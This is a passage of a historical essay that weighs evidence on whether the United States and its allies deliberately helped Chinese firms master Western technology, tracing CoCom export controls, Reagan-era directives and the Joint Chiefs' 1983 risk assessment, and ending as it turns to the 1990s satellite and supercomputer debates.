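# Did the West Mean to Build Up China's Technology Firms? The Record, and What It Implies for Export Controls

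## The claim and how to test it

In 1972 the Nixon administration lifted an embargo that had stopped Americans from trading with the People's Republic of China for 23 years. Over the following decades American, European and Japanese firms sold machinery to Chinese customers, licensed designs to them and built factories in China, while tens of thousands of Chinese students went abroad to study science and engineering. Chinese firms now sell telephone networks and many other products around the world, often in competition with the companies that once supplied them. From the 1970s to about 2017, US governments encouraged much of this commerce under a policy of building trade and diplomatic ties with China, which its makers called engagement. The US government has since turned towards restriction, mainly through export controls, which are legal rules that forbid certain exports or require a government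 licence for them.

How much of this did Western governments mean to happen? In its strongest form, the claim of intent is that the United States and its allies set out, for reasons of national power, to pass their technology to Chinese firms so that those firms would master it and become suppliers to the world. That is really three claims:

1. Governments wanted technology to reach Chinese firms.
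2. Governments wanted those firms to absorb it, that is, to learn to reproduce and improve it.
3. Governments wanted those firms to become global suppliers, selling their own technology in many countries against Western competitors.

The later sections apply the same three questions to every case. Did governments want the transfer? Did they want Chinese firms to master the technology? Did they want those firms to sell it worldwide? The answer to one can be yes while the answer to the next is no. A government may be glad to sell finished computers but hope that the customer comes back for the next model rather than learning to build its own. It may want a partner to build its own radars because a common enemy is nearby, but not want the partner to export them.

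### Who says it

The best-known version is Donald Trump's. "We've rebuilt China," he told the *New York Times* in March 2016. He was talking about money, not technology. He thought currency devaluation and bad trade deals had drained money from the United States. *Donald Trump says China's economic growth is thanks to the United States* (Qiu, 2016) checked the remark for PolitiFact and rated it "Half True" after economists told Qiu that China's own reforms had driven much of its growth. Trump used the line again at an Ohio rally in August 2018, as Fortune's *Trump Says the U.S. Now Has the Upper Hand on China* (2018) reported. On another occasion, in a clip that Grabien transcribed, he compared the United States to a piggy bank in the care of people who had no idea what they were doing, which is an accusation of incompetence rather than intent.

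Two months after the rally, Mike Pence, then vice president, put the phrase in its fullest context. In *On the Administration's Policy toward China*, Pence (2018) quoted Trump's "We rebuilt China" and credited American investment with much of the country's growth. He said that Beijing had extracted technology through forced transfer and theft. In his account, earlier presidents opened the American economy to China in the hope that political freedom would follow, then ignored what Beijing was doing and in many cases "abetted" it. Even that word, his harshest for them, implies that the United States helped with a plan that was China's. The White House's *2025 National Security Strategy* (2025) likewise attributes the plan to China, describing American elites across four administrations as "willing enablers of China's strategy or in denial".

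Scholars and policy analysts come closer. Mearsheimer (2021), in *The Inevitable Rivalry*, wrote that there was no other known case of a great power "actively fostering the rise of a peer competitor". He means "actively fostering" literally, since he argues that engagement sought to make China richer. But his complaint about technology is that Washington let it flow "with few limits", and he adds that none of the engagers foresaw what would follow if their policy failed. On his account, the enrichment was deliberate, but the policy on technology was lax and nobody had planned for the result. Whether Washington could have held China back at all is disputed, as RAND's *Shaping China's Ambitions* (2022) illustrates.

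Bryan Burack, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, goes further in *Frenemies*. He argues that the United States "pumped military technology into China for decades", at first to counter the Soviet Union and later in the hope of democratising China and profiting from its rise. The Soviet part is well supported. In *The Origins of Engagement*, a chapter of his book *Getting China Wrong*, the political scientist Aaron Friedberg describes American strategists of the 1970s and 1980s looking for ways to strengthen China's economy, armed forces and technology to make it a stronger counterweight to Moscow. This is the strongest evidence for the claim. It supports part one and probably some of part two, but only for the Cold War period.

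Michael Pillsbury, a former US defence official, is the author most likely to come up in an argument about deliberate help. According to Barnes & Noble's description of his *The Hundred-Year Marathon*, the US government has aided China's ambitions "sometimes unwittingly and sometimes deliberately". Pillsbury's own explanation is milder. In a passage quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *China's Secret Strategy Exposed*, he recalls believing that American aid would produce a democratic, peaceful China "without ambitions of regional or even global dominance". He was thinking more of power than of market share, but it is hard to infer from that hope a wish for Chinese firms to dominate world industries.

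Others blame companies. A 2026 *New York Times* article argued that Apple and other American firms had "effectively given away" know-how, machinery and talent, which a Global Times editorial disputed in People's Daily Online's *Is China's tech progress something 'given away' by major foreign corporations?* (2026). Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, writing for the Pell Center, says that US companies have handed over critical technology "knowingly and persistently". A book chapter on the O'Reilly platform describes the West in a heading as "creating China as a new technological superpower", and gives the business opportunity as the reason. In all three accounts, it is firms that act knowingly, and they do so for profit.

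None of these people asserts all three parts. The nearest thing to a master plan appears in a fringe work, *China: The World's First Technate* (Davis, 2022), which attributes one to private elites such as the Rockefellers. The full claim combines a Cold War policy that did exist, a later policy of hopeful trade, and much anger at corporations. It is still worth testing because government documents support at least one of its parts.

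### Four grades of intent

Suppose a baker hires an apprentice and wants her to learn the ovens because he needs someone to open up at five in the morning. He knows that trained apprentices sometimes leave, but he hires her anyway. He keeps his best recipe in a locked drawer. It hasn't occurred to him that in ten years she might be supplying every café in town. If that happens, he will have trained his own competitor without meaning to.

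The baker's four attitudes are the grades that the cases need:

- **Sought:** the government acted in order to bring the result about.
- **Accepted:** it foresaw the result and went ahead for other reasons.
- **Limited:** it foresaw the result, disliked it and tried to hold it down, while letting some trade go on.
- **Not considered:** officials did not weigh the result at all.

A government had a strategic aim only if it sought the transfer for reasons of national power or security. One that pushed a sale through to please its exporters sought the transfer for commercial reasons.

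Much of the public argument shifts from one grade to another. Calling past officials "willing enablers" implies that they accepted the outcome. The American Interest's *How China Rode the Foreign Technology Wave* (2019) says that the leaders who backed China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets the rules of global trade, "had no idea" where their decision would lead and expected one-sided gains for the United States. That puts them in the lowest grade. Both accounts criticize the same people, but they cannot both be right about the same decision.

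A single policy can also receive different grades on different questions. A government that wants China to be able to resist a Soviet attack, but not to threaten American forces, will release an older radar and withhold the newer one. The restriction shows the limit of what the government wanted to transfer, but does not disprove that it wanted to transfer some technology.

### What counts as evidence

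Huawei's success is as consistent with American carelessness, or with good engineering at Huawei, as with a deliberate American effort to build it up. Evidence of intent therefore has to come from what governments wrote and did at the time.

Presidential directives are useful evidence of intent because a president addresses them to the officials who must carry them out, and has little reason to flatter anyone. Ronald Reagan signed one in 1984 supporting China's modernisation. But directives can be too broad to show a specific aim. "Modernisation" can cover steel mills, missiles and telephone exchanges, and a president can favour it without considering what Chinese firms might one day export.

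Licensing rules are narrower because officials must name items and performance levels in them. If a rule allows one machine but bars the next model up, a historian can see how advanced a machine the government was willing to let China buy.

Internal assessments (intelligence estimates, memoranda between departments) are the best way to tell a result that officials accepted from one they never considered. Friedberg quotes a 1981 State Department memorandum whose drafters argued that a weak China would serve only America's adversaries. This shows that some officials actively wanted a stronger China, but not that they wanted a Chinese competitor to AT&T.

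A government also shows how much it wants a result by what it will sacrifice or risk for it, as when it lends public money, overrides its own military or quarrels with an ally. The Reagan administration, for example, used the Export–Import Bank, a federal lender, to help finance sales to China. But such loans also help the American seller, so they are better evidence that the government wanted the sale than that it wanted the buyer to learn from it. It is safer to infer an intent to restrict. A government that blocks a profitable sale despite complaints from its own industry very probably does mean to limit something.

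Speeches are the weakest evidence. Bill Clinton needed votes in Congress when he told Americans in 2000 that friends of freedom in China should support its trade deal, and Pence, describing the same decision 18 years later, was using the failure of the old policy to justify a new one. Participants' recollections are stronger evidence, particularly when read alongside documents. A former State Department official, whom Friedberg cites, recalled that the motive for loosening controls in the 1980s was "overwhelmingly strategic" and had nothing to do with commerce. This recollection would be weak evidence on its own, but with the memorandum and the directive it is fairly strong. Hugo Meijer uses the same method on a larger scale in *Trading with the Enemy*, a history of US controls on military-related exports to China since 1979, checking 199 interviews against declassified papers and leaked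 diplomatic cables.

The absence of a document ordering officials to build up Chinese exporters is some evidence that there was no such policy in the 1980s, because historians have had decades to look for one. It is much weaker evidence about decisions of the past ten years, since governments release their files late. For those decisions, the argument has to rely more on published rules and on what governments did.

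### Whose intent

Neither "the West" nor the US government acts with a single intention. The Commerce Department both promotes and polices American exports. The Defense Department worries about facing American technology in battle, while the State Department manages relations with Beijing. Bateman (2022), in *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, found that legal powers over technology are scattered among agencies that can easily work against each other. He also sorted the people arguing over policy into restrictionists, who think technology ties mostly favour Beijing, cooperationists, who think they mostly benefit America, and centrists in between. A memorandum from one department may therefore record a view that the government did not adopt.

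A claim about Western intent has to hold for each country, and evidence of what the US government wanted cannot settle what the French or Japanese government wanted. If the United States refuses a sale, a German or Japanese firm may take the order, and its government may welcome the sale. For that reason, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through a committee, CoCom, until 1994.

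Companies want revenue, and will sometimes share know-how to gain access to a market. Mearsheimer notes that the head of the US Chamber of Commerce described business's campaign for China's WTO entry as a "nonstop lobbying blitz". Burack cites a more recent example, a 2024 *Financial Times* finding that the investment arm of the chipmaker Intel held stakes in more than 40 Chinese technology start-ups, 15 of them semiconductor firms. At the time, Intel was the largest recipient of federal grants under a law meant to strengthen American chipmaking, and the government was working to keep advanced chips out of China.

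The Chinese government's aim of absorbing foreign technology is well documented. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) describes its policy of "indigenous innovation" as an effort to turn foreign technologies into Chinese ones. Western consent to a deal does not show that the West shared this aim, because a seller can know what the buyer hopes to learn and bet that the buyer will fail.

### How technology moves

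Technology transfer is the passing of equipment, designs, skills or know-how from one country's firms or institutions to another's. How much the recipient learns varies greatly by channel. A firm that buys a machine can use it, and may learn more by taking it apart. A firm that licenses a design pays for the right to make the product, and usually gets drawings and sometimes help. In a joint venture, which a foreign firm and a Chinese firm own together, engineers from both sides work in the same plant, and the local staff learn things that aren't in the drawings. Beijing has increasingly made technology transfer a condition of doing business, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Knowledge also moves with people. By Friedberg's count, about 80,000 Chinese citizens went to study in the United States during the 1980s, most of them in science and engineering.

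Some technology reaches China without permission, through theft or smuggling. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition* traces smuggling back to the Communist Party's wartime years and finds it "back in vogue". Theft and smuggling affect how well export controls work, but they are not evidence that the government of the country that lost the technology wanted the transfer.

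The hardest decisions concern dual-use items, which are goods, software or know-how with both civilian and military uses. Presidents Nixon and Ford approved the export of such items to China, including satellite ground stations, civilian jets and high-speed computers. A fast computer can forecast the weather or help design a warhead, and the exporter has little control over how the buyer uses it after delivery.

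### How Washington decides

An American firm that wants to export a dual-use item first checks the Commerce Control List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains. Whether the firm needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Most ordinary goods don't need one. The rules cover know-how as well as hardware, so showing controlled technical data to a foreign engineer in California can count as an export to that engineer's country. The State Department handles weapons exports separately.

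If the item needs a licence, the firm applies to BIS, and the Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review the application. Energy takes part because it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. A 1995 executive order gives each reviewing department 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If they disagree, the case goes to a committee chaired by a Commerce official. A department that disagrees with the chair's decision can appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, then to a cabinet-level board and finally to the president. Officials can also approve a sale with conditions, such as limits on where a machine may be located and who may operate it.

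An approved licence is better evidence of intent than a sale that needed no licence, because the US government decided on that particular sale, often after an argument. When no licence was needed, the sale shows only where the government had set the limits of its controls, perhaps years earlier and with some other product in mind.

The Entity List, which BIS has published since 1997, restricts exports according to who receives them, whereas ordinary controls depend on the item and its destination. Exporters need a licence to supply the foreign organisations on the list, and officials often refuse it. For many of these organisations, the requirement covers even everyday goods that a neighbouring firm could buy without one. Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined in some cases by the Treasury, can add a name by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one.

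A place on the list does not freeze an organisation's assets or stop Americans from buying its products. The Treasury's much harsher Specially Designated Nationals List does both. Burack counted fewer than 800 Chinese people and organisations on it in late 2024. Journalists tend to call all of these lists "blacklists", but Bateman shows that the restrictions vary widely between firms. When he wrote, SenseTime, which makes facial-recognition software, and Hytera, which makes two-way radios, were among the Chinese firms that Washington had targeted most, yet they had no restrictions in common. Huawei was under nearly all the restrictions that applied to either firm, and several more that applied to no one else.

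## The 1980s: technology for a counterweight to the Soviet Union

For two decades after the Korean War broke out in 1950, the United States and its allies tried to keep strategic technology out of China. Policy shifted over about fifteen years, and by 1983 Ronald Reagan's national security adviser was telling the export-licensing departments to help China build a modern economy. For most of that time Washington was reluctant, and Japan, Britain and France pressed it to let them sell to China.

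### How CoCom worked

CoCom was an informal body that began work in Paris in 1950. By the end of the 1980s it had 17 members, all NATO countries except Japan and Australia. They kept common lists of arms, nuclear materials and dual-use goods that needed special treatment if the buyer was a communist country. When a firm found a civilian customer for a listed item, its government could ask the other members for an exception to allow that one sale. The members worked by consensus, so one member's objection could hold up another's sale.

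Outside the committee, Washington also had influence over its allies' exports, because it claimed the right to license foreign products that contained American parts or know-how. In 1971 the British government asked for American permission before John Brown Engineering sold gas turbines to China, because the design used General Electric's know-how.

At first the allies restricted exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union, a gap officials called the "China differential". They closed it in 1957 but opened a new one at the end of the 1960s, when they eased licensing of 42 items for Moscow and refused to do the same for Beijing, hoping to slow China's nuclear weapons programme. In *Computers for China*, the historian Bingyi Gong (2025) traced the arguments that followed, using Japanese, American, Chinese, British and French archives. By March 1975 CoCom had dropped 41 of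 the 42 items from the differential, leaving only computers.

Computers were hard to agree on because they had both civilian and military uses. At a CoCom meeting in November 1968, the American delegation argued against letting China have any computer on the control list, since it might use one to raise the yield of its weapons or the accuracy of its missiles. The British delegate pointed to civilian uses such as geological surveys and population censuses, and Japan had already told the State Department that it would not accept tighter controls. Both governments were spending money to build up their own computer industries, which needed customers.

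### Allies in competition

Richard Nixon began to relax the American embargo in December 1969, when he let American companies import Chinese goods through third countries. At first he meant this as a diplomatic signal to Beijing. He authorised selective export licences in April 1970 and opened the way to sales of non-strategic goods in 1971. American firms still arrived late. About forty of their representatives attended the Canton trade fair in the spring of 1972 and signed contracts worth $1.78 million, less than one per cent of the fair's business. The State Department complained that the differential hurt American companies most. Their computers were more advanced than their rivals' and so were the ones the controls stopped.

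The sale of a Cyber 172 computer shows how the system worked. In 1974 the French subsidiary of Control Data, an American company, signed a $6.7 million contract to sell China the machine for processing seismic data from offshore oil exploration. It had beaten Control Data's Canadian subsidiary to the deal. Because the technology was American, the sale needed a licence from Washington as well as CoCom's consent. Control Data applied in May 1975. American officials wanted safeguards against military use, the Chinese importer refused on-site inspection, and the French government pressed for a decision. Control Data eventually offered to station a technician at the site for 18 months, which the importer accepted in principle, though it would not give him unrestricted access. The Commerce Department approved the sale in October 1976, and the American delegate withdrew his objection in CoCom. The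 computer reached China in September 1979, five years after the contract.

Considerations besides security also played a part. Senior American officials described the approval, which came the month after Mao Zedong died, as a gesture of support for his successors. France and Control Data both wanted the order.

Allies could use the same rules against the United States. In 1978 the United States asked CoCom to approve the sale of an IBM 370/138 to a factory in Shenyang. Japan objected that it should submit the application, because IBM's Japanese subsidiary had assembled the machine. West Germany agreed. The United States withdrew its request, Japan submitted its own, and CoCom approved it. The argument was about which country would get credit for the export, and nobody seems to have thought the computer itself was a problem.

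Gong attributes the loosening to rivalry among allies who needed one another's consent to sell. A government that blocked a competitor's sale could expect trouble with its own next application, so each had a reason to approve the others' sales. Some sales went ahead without consent. In 1972, for example, a French company used a Swiss subsidiary to sell China an instrument for tracking missiles.

The allies' motives were mostly commercial. Japan's trade minister promised China advanced technology in 1975 in return for oil, and British Petroleum sought the same bargain. In 1979 the American government acquired a separate, non-commercial reason to supply China with technology. Without it, the early computer sales would be evidence that Western governments wanted exports and little else.

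### Twice the Soviet level

Gerald Ford, and Jimmy Carter in his first two years, tried to treat China and the Soviet Union alike to avoid upsetting relations with Moscow. Carter gave this up as relations with Moscow worsened. In August 1979 his vice president, Walter Mondale, told Chinese leaders that Washington would ease controls on several kinds of advanced technology. Two months later the Defense Department rewrote its guidelines so that it could approve a computer for China that it would refuse to the Soviet Union. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December. By the following spring the CoCom members had agreed in essence to favour China, a policy that Gong calls the "China tilt".

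In January 1980, the Carter administration also announced that it was willing to sell China non-lethal military equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service (1981), the offers provoked Soviet criticism and a dispute in Washington, where some analysts wanted to supply weapons as well.

Reagan expanded the policy he inherited from Carter. The State Department's *Paper on Export Control Policy Toward China* (1981) set out options ranging from keeping Carter's practice to removing China from CoCom's controls altogether. Reagan chose a middle course. According to a later government memorandum, *PRC Export Licensing Policy*, his directive of June 1981 called for approvals at "significantly higher technical levels than at present", though still somewhat below the level for other friendly countries outside the American alliances. Under what officials called the "two times rule", the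 benchmark was twice the level that Washington had licensed to the Soviet Union before the invasion of Afghanistan. China could therefore buy a computer about twice as fast as the Soviet Union could have bought then.

That September Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 11, *Munitions/Technology Transfer to the People's Republic of China* (1981). It set four "special mission areas" in which officials were to minimize the risk: nuclear weapons and their delivery systems, anti-submarine warfare, electronic warfare, and intelligence gathering. Transfers were not to add much to China's ability to attack or to send forces far from home. But Reagan was willing to consider supplying weapons, parts and technical help for conventional defence, and even licensing some production in China.

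The offer of licensed production is important because such production gives a partner's factories new abilities, whereas a partner that receives only finished weapons has to come back for more. Reagan excluded sensitive technologies from the offer, but he was otherwise prepared to let Chinese industry learn.

The two times rule did not work well. *Technology Transfer for China* (Wolfowitz 1983), an April 1983 memorandum by the State Department's senior official for East Asia, summed up four months of discussion among the agencies. No agency wanted tighter controls, and because of China's military capabilities, none wanted to remove them entirely. According to a paper attached to the memorandum, officials had approved more than 97 per cent of the trade with China in 1982, measured in dollars, but technology still ranked second only to Taiwan as a cause of friction. The refusals fell on the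 advanced items that Beijing wanted most. In the four mission areas, the rule and the other controls together often left China with much the same goods as the Soviet bloc.

One proposal was to replace the rule with a level of 75 per cent of what the rest of the world could readily buy. Another was to raise the level in practice by defining the dangerous technologies more narrowly, and to have the president state openly that the United States would accept more risk in return for wider security gains. The agencies also considered moving China from Category P, which contained only China, to Category V in the export regulations, which included American allies and friendly countries such as India. The paper noted that the move would please Beijing even if the national security controls stayed, and that Washington could still "tighten the screws later if needed".

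On 9 June 1983 Reagan ordered China's move to Category V, in keeping with a policy of treating it as a friendly, non-allied country. CoCom's controls still applied. He also set up a group to decide how the new status should affect individual licences, and the group gave part of the work to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services.

### What the Joint Chiefs expected

The Chiefs supported the policy, although they had good reason to be suspicious of it, since their forces would face any weapons that China built with American help. In July their chairman, General John Vessey (1983), sent the defence secretary a long study, *Assessment of the Risks and Benefits in the Transfer of Advanced Technology*. In it the Chiefs described American export policy as supporting China's development "insofar as it maintains China as a counterweight to Soviet power", with the risks to the United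 States and its allies at a manageable level.

Soviet forces along the Chinese border had been growing by roughly one division every two years. A China that could defend itself complicated Soviet planning and tied down Soviet troops and aircraft. The Chiefs also hoped that technology would keep Beijing leaning towards the West and draw it further into the world. But the phrase "insofar as" shows that their support was conditional, and that they wanted China to develop because of the effect a stronger China would have on Moscow.

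They distinguished a risk from a threat. Any transfer that made Chinese forces more capable carried some risk, but it became a threat only if China could then endanger American interests or the United States' ability to defend them. They therefore wanted to replace the 1981 instruction to "minimize" risk, which some officials had taken to cover any possible risk, with a standard of a "manageable level" of risk. A licensing officer could then approve a sale even if he could imagine a military use for it.

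The Chiefs also proposed dropping the two times rule. It had been a real step in 1981, they thought, because it separated China from the Soviet Union. Since then Reagan had put China in Category V and its leaders had come to expect much more, so that a benchmark tied to Soviet purchases was now inappropriate and might do harm. In its place they suggested a test in two stages. An official would begin by asking whether the request involved one of three kinds of technology:

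- basic production technology at its most advanced stage;
- state-of-the-art military technology or a weapon system;
- mature but sensitive technology that the United States shared only with its closest allies or kept under strict control of its own, such as ways of making submarines quieter.

If the item was in the last group, the official would recommend refusal at once. Requests in the other two groups went through a checklist: whether the sale would improve the global balance of power, whether it would help China develop a military capability that could threaten American interests, whether China could build the technology into advanced weapons, and whether the sale would set a bad precedent. If the answers were satisfactory, the Chiefs recommended approval. They expected less advanced technology to strengthen Chinese forces eventually, but not to make them much more threatening.

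The Chiefs were willing to let China learn to manufacture, provided that America stayed ahead. The Pentagon's Bucy report of 1976 had already distinguished know-how from products, and the Chiefs knew that know-how would bring China the more lasting benefit. They still wanted to reserve only the most advanced production technology for the United States, and did not object to transfers of older methods.

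They were confident that it would stay ahead because they expected China to learn slowly. To test this, they compared the existing policy with a much more liberal one for the nuclear forces, army, air force and navy. They concluded that neither policy would appreciably change the imbalance between China and the Soviet Union within twenty years. China would probably need until the mid-1990s to absorb most technologies that arrived in the 1980s and begin producing weapons based on them. Its factories had trouble moving from prototypes to serial production. China was also short of money and had not bought many of the items its army was thought to want, even though Washington had already approved them.

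The forecast was less comforting for the air force. The Chiefs thought liberal access might cut the lag of Chinese radars, missiles and electronic warfare equipment behind American ones from more than twenty years to as little as five. They also assumed that Beijing would send technology wherever it wanted, whatever its importers had promised about the end user.

After these reassurances, the Chiefs warned that the largest effects of a liberal policy would not appear until about the turn of the century, when China would have spent some years combining technologies it had acquired legally or illegally. If China also progressed faster than expected, the result "could pose serious threats to the United States, its allies, and its interests" in the twenty-first century. The Chiefs explained that this would be hard to prevent because the more technology China absorbed, the better it would become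 at producing its own, and the less an American refusal would matter.

In that passage, the Chiefs foresaw that China might master the technology and become dangerous. They tried to limit the risk by asking for case-by-case review of military technology and a short list of absolute refusals. They accepted the remaining risk and endorsed the policy because the Soviet threat already existed, while the Chinese one was at least fifteen years away.

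### From assessment to presidential policy

William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, turned the findings into instructions in a memorandum to the secretaries of state, defence, commerce and energy, the head of the CIA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The memorandum survives in the same file as Vessey's study. Clark wrote that American policy should "provide China with the technical capabilities to build a modern economy". The purpose was to strengthen China technically and militarily in ways that did not threaten the United States or its allies in the region.

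No other document of the period supports the strong claim of intent as well as this one. In it, Clark gave officials secret orders on how to decide cases. A country cannot build a modern economy from imported machines that its own engineers do not understand, so the instruction implies that Chinese firms should learn from what they imported.

It came with a "green line", below which the Commerce Department could approve exports without asking the Defense Department, and a "red line" around a few narrow areas, above which officials were to presume refusal. For everything in between, officials had to consider whether the item would add significantly to one of six military capabilities: the four mission areas of 1981, air superiority, and the ability to project power abroad. They also had to consider whether safeguards could prevent military use, and whether the gain from tying down Soviet resources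 outweighed the risk.

One of Clark's tests is evidence against the idea that Washington wanted China to master everything. It implied that an official had more reason to refuse a licence if China could integrate the technology into advanced weapons. Part of the case for selling sensitive equipment to China was that it would not be able to do much with it.

Reagan set out the wider policy in National Security Decision Directive 140, *The President's Visit to the People's Republic of China*, which he signed on 21 April 1984, shortly before travelling to Beijing. He listed three objectives. The first two were for China to stay independent of the Soviet Union and to continue opening its economy and loosening its political system. The third was "To help China modernize", on the grounds that a strong, secure and stable China could be a force for peace "if the two objectives above are realized".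 The means included a "liberalized technology transfer policy". Reagan also called the transfer of suitable civilian and military technology "necessary and desirable" for upgrading some of China's defences.

Reagan's directive made American support conditional on China's keeping its distance from Moscow and continuing its reforms. People who quote the directive as proof that America set out to build up China tend to leave out this condition. The directive is still strong evidence of that aim, because Reagan listed China's modernisation as an objective in its own right and explicitly linked technology to it.

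The directive also shows that the administration was willing to accept a military danger its own generals had described, but much less willing to spend money on China. Reagan wanted Congress to repeal old laws that barred aid to China, but he had no plans to offer aid or cheap loans. Development finance was to come mainly from private American companies, with help from federal lenders and insurers. He also proposed cooperation in energy, transport and telecommunications, more student exchanges, and a seat for a Chinese astronaut on the Space Shuttle.

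### Licences and trade by 1987

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Transfer to China* (1987), a study for Congress, gives the best picture of the results. It found that four administrations had supported the basic idea that helping China modernise served American interests. Two-way trade had passed $8 billion a year. About 17,000 Chinese students and scholars were at American universities, most of them in science and engineering, and the study counted this among the most effective forms of technology transfer.

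U.S. licensing was slower than the directives suggest. The average application to export to China took 57 days in April 1987, an improvement, but applications sent to other agencies took almost six months, including CoCom's review. In January 1987, 134 applications worth $145 million had been waiting for more than a year. Other CoCom governments usually decided within weeks, even on sophisticated equipment. Washington also controlled some items that were not on CoCom's list.

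Computers remained central to licensed exports to China. Their share of the export licences for China that the Commerce Department processed rose from 22 per cent in 1979 to 41 per cent in 1981, according to Gong. By 1986 computing equipment accounted for almost 80 per cent of the value of approved licences. The green zone, in which approval was likely, had grown to cover items in 30 categories of the control list.

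American exporters did not do especially well out of the policy. Japan sold twice as much to China as the United States did, and American exports to China were lower in 1986 than in 1980 because farm sales fell by more than machinery sales grew. Japan and West Germany ran aid programmes in China that brought their companies business, while the United States had no such programme. If the strategic argument had been a cover for commerce, one would expect the United States to have done more to promote its exports.

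The study supports the Joint Chiefs' view of China's ability to absorb foreign technology, at least for the first few years. Britain had transferred the technology for the Spey jet engine, but the Chinese military factory never managed to make the engine successfully. American Motors' joint venture to build jeeps in Beijing got only 10 to 15 per cent of its content from Chinese suppliers, and it needed about 75 per cent to export at a profit. Computers sometimes sat unused for lack of trained staff or electricity. The Office of Technology Assessment found very few examples of successful reverse engineering, and little evidence that imported dual-use technology had done much for China's armed forces.

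McDonnell Douglas was among the exceptions. It had begun producing 25 airliners with a Shanghai company, under American supervision and to American safety standards, and had brought 150 Chinese employees to California to train as managers. The researchers also thought that technology would have its greatest military effect in the long run, by spurring research and growth across the economy. Like the Chiefs, who had given a similar warning in 1983, they did not see this as a reason to stop the policy. They judged the direct risk to the United States to be moderate at worst and expected China to need several decades to become a superpower.

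### What Washington wanted, and until when

From about 1979, the American government wanted technology transferred to China for a strategic reason, to strengthen it against Moscow. The directives, the Chiefs' assessment and Clark's instructions all support this, and they were written by people who would have to live with the consequences. America's allies had wanted to sell to China for longer, but the record of their computer sales shows that they were looking for orders and oil, and the evidence does not support a similar strategic plan on their part.

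Washington wanted Chinese firms to master some of the technology. Clark wanted China to have the capabilities for a modern economy, and Reagan was open to licensed production of defensive weapons. But Washington tried to limit what Chinese firms could master at the cutting edge of production and in the six military areas. When CoCom discussed the China tilt in 1980, the allies disagreed. France wanted to favour China in sales of technology as well as equipment, while Japan worried about how far the technology would spread.

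Nothing in these documents suggests that officials wanted Chinese firms to sell the technology worldwide. That absence would be weak evidence if the documents covered only weapons, but Reagan's 1984 directive also had a long passage on trade. The passage went into details such as grain purchases and a shipping agreement, but set no goal for Chinese companies in foreign markets.

Some people did want Chinese factories to export. In 1979 General Electric offered to modernise factories in Shanghai and expected them to make black-and-white televisions for American customers in return. Carter's trade agreement with China, which Congress approved in January 1980, gave Chinese goods the same tariff treatment as goods from most other countries. Both would help China manufacture for foreign buyers, but neither depended on a Chinese firm having its own technology and competing with General Electric.

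In 1987 the Office of Technology Assessment reported that some observers feared China would become another Japan or Korea, potentially a much more powerful one, and so wanted great caution in sharing technology. China's neighbours had similar misgivings. The office expected Chinese exports to grow quickly but thought that Korea, Taiwan, Mexico and Brazil would feel the competition more than the United States would. It accepted the prospect of some Chinese competition because it thought the competition would be mild, but nobody in these papers sought it.

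The policy ended in two steps. The first came after the Chinese army killed demonstrators in Beijing on 4 June 1989. Since 1981 the allies had allowed China better technology than they allowed the Soviet Union. A select committee of the U.S. House of Representatives later found that, after the killings, CoCom did not loosen controls on any further items specifically for China. Congress also imposed sanctions. The second step came in December 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up. The Joint Chiefs had supported China's development only insofar as it helped against Moscow, so they no longer had that reason to support it, although CoCom itself lasted until 1994.

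## The 1990s: satellites and supercomputers

After the Soviet Union collapsed, American officials had no agreed reason either to strengthen China or to hold it back. During the Cold War, security had usually come before trade when the two conflicted. In 1994 Winston Lord, the State Department's senior official for East Asia, asked how Washington could reconcile its competing goals now that security no longer supplied "a clear hierarchy" (quoted in Meijer, *Power and Plenty in US-China Strategic Competition*). China was a fast-growing customer, but it was also selling missile technology to Pakistan, and its army had fired on its own citizens in 1989. American agencies weighed these facts differently, and they fought over exports including communications satellites and fast computers.

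### After CoCom

When CoCom closed in March 1994, its members lost their veto over one another's sales. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 without one. Wassenaar's members, including Russia, keep common lists of arms and dual-use goods and tell one another about some of their sales and refusals, but each government decides for itself what to license.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons, concludes that CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. Losing the veto still mattered, because a foreign supplier was now more likely to fill an order that the United States refused. This had already happened to the satellite maker Hughes. In August 1993 the United States imposed sanctions on China over the missile sales to Pakistan, and its allies did not follow. A few months later China's space agency said it would sign a contract worth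 up to $100 million with Deutsche Aerospace of Munich to build two communications satellites jointly. Hughes had expected to win that contract, according to *The international trade in launch services* (van Fenema, 1999), a legal study of the rocket business.

### The "run faster" argument

Meijer gives four reasons why Washington could no longer contain China technologically as it had contained the Soviet Union. Multilateral controls were weaker, commercial technology had spread around the world, China could make more for itself, and American companies with business in China were pressing for looser rules. He also found that a growing number of people in Washington had stopped treating exports and military strength as a trade-off and were arguing that the right exports would help keep America ahead.

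Their case became known as "run faster". If China could buy a computer from Japan or wire together several smaller ones, an American refusal to sell would not deny it computing power. The refusal would, however, deprive an American company of revenue it used to develop the next model. The Pentagon increasingly bought electronics from companies that depended on civilian customers, so a weaker computer industry would eventually mean weaker American forces. It was therefore better to sell this year's machine and spend the money on next year's, while closely guarding a short list of military technologies.

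The argument assumes that the technology cannot be controlled, which has to be checked for each product. It also assumes that the seller can turn its revenue into a new lead faster than the buyer can catch up. In 1999 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, doubted that this second assumption would remain true. It warned that the spread of technology challenged the belief that the United States would always have much better access to it than its adversaries.

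Support was strongest in the industry and in the Commerce Department, under Ron Brown and his under secretary William Reinsch. C. Michael Armstrong, the head of Hughes, lobbied against the 1993 sanctions and later chaired Bill Clinton's Export Council. Opponents included two Pentagon export reviewers, Michael Maloof and Peter Leitner; a former defence official, Henry Sokolski; and many Republicans in Congress. The Pentagon was divided. Maloof kept a diary of cases in which he thought his own superiors had been too lenient, and the department's spokesman attributed his charges to "ideological differences" about China.

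### Why American satellites flew on Chinese rockets

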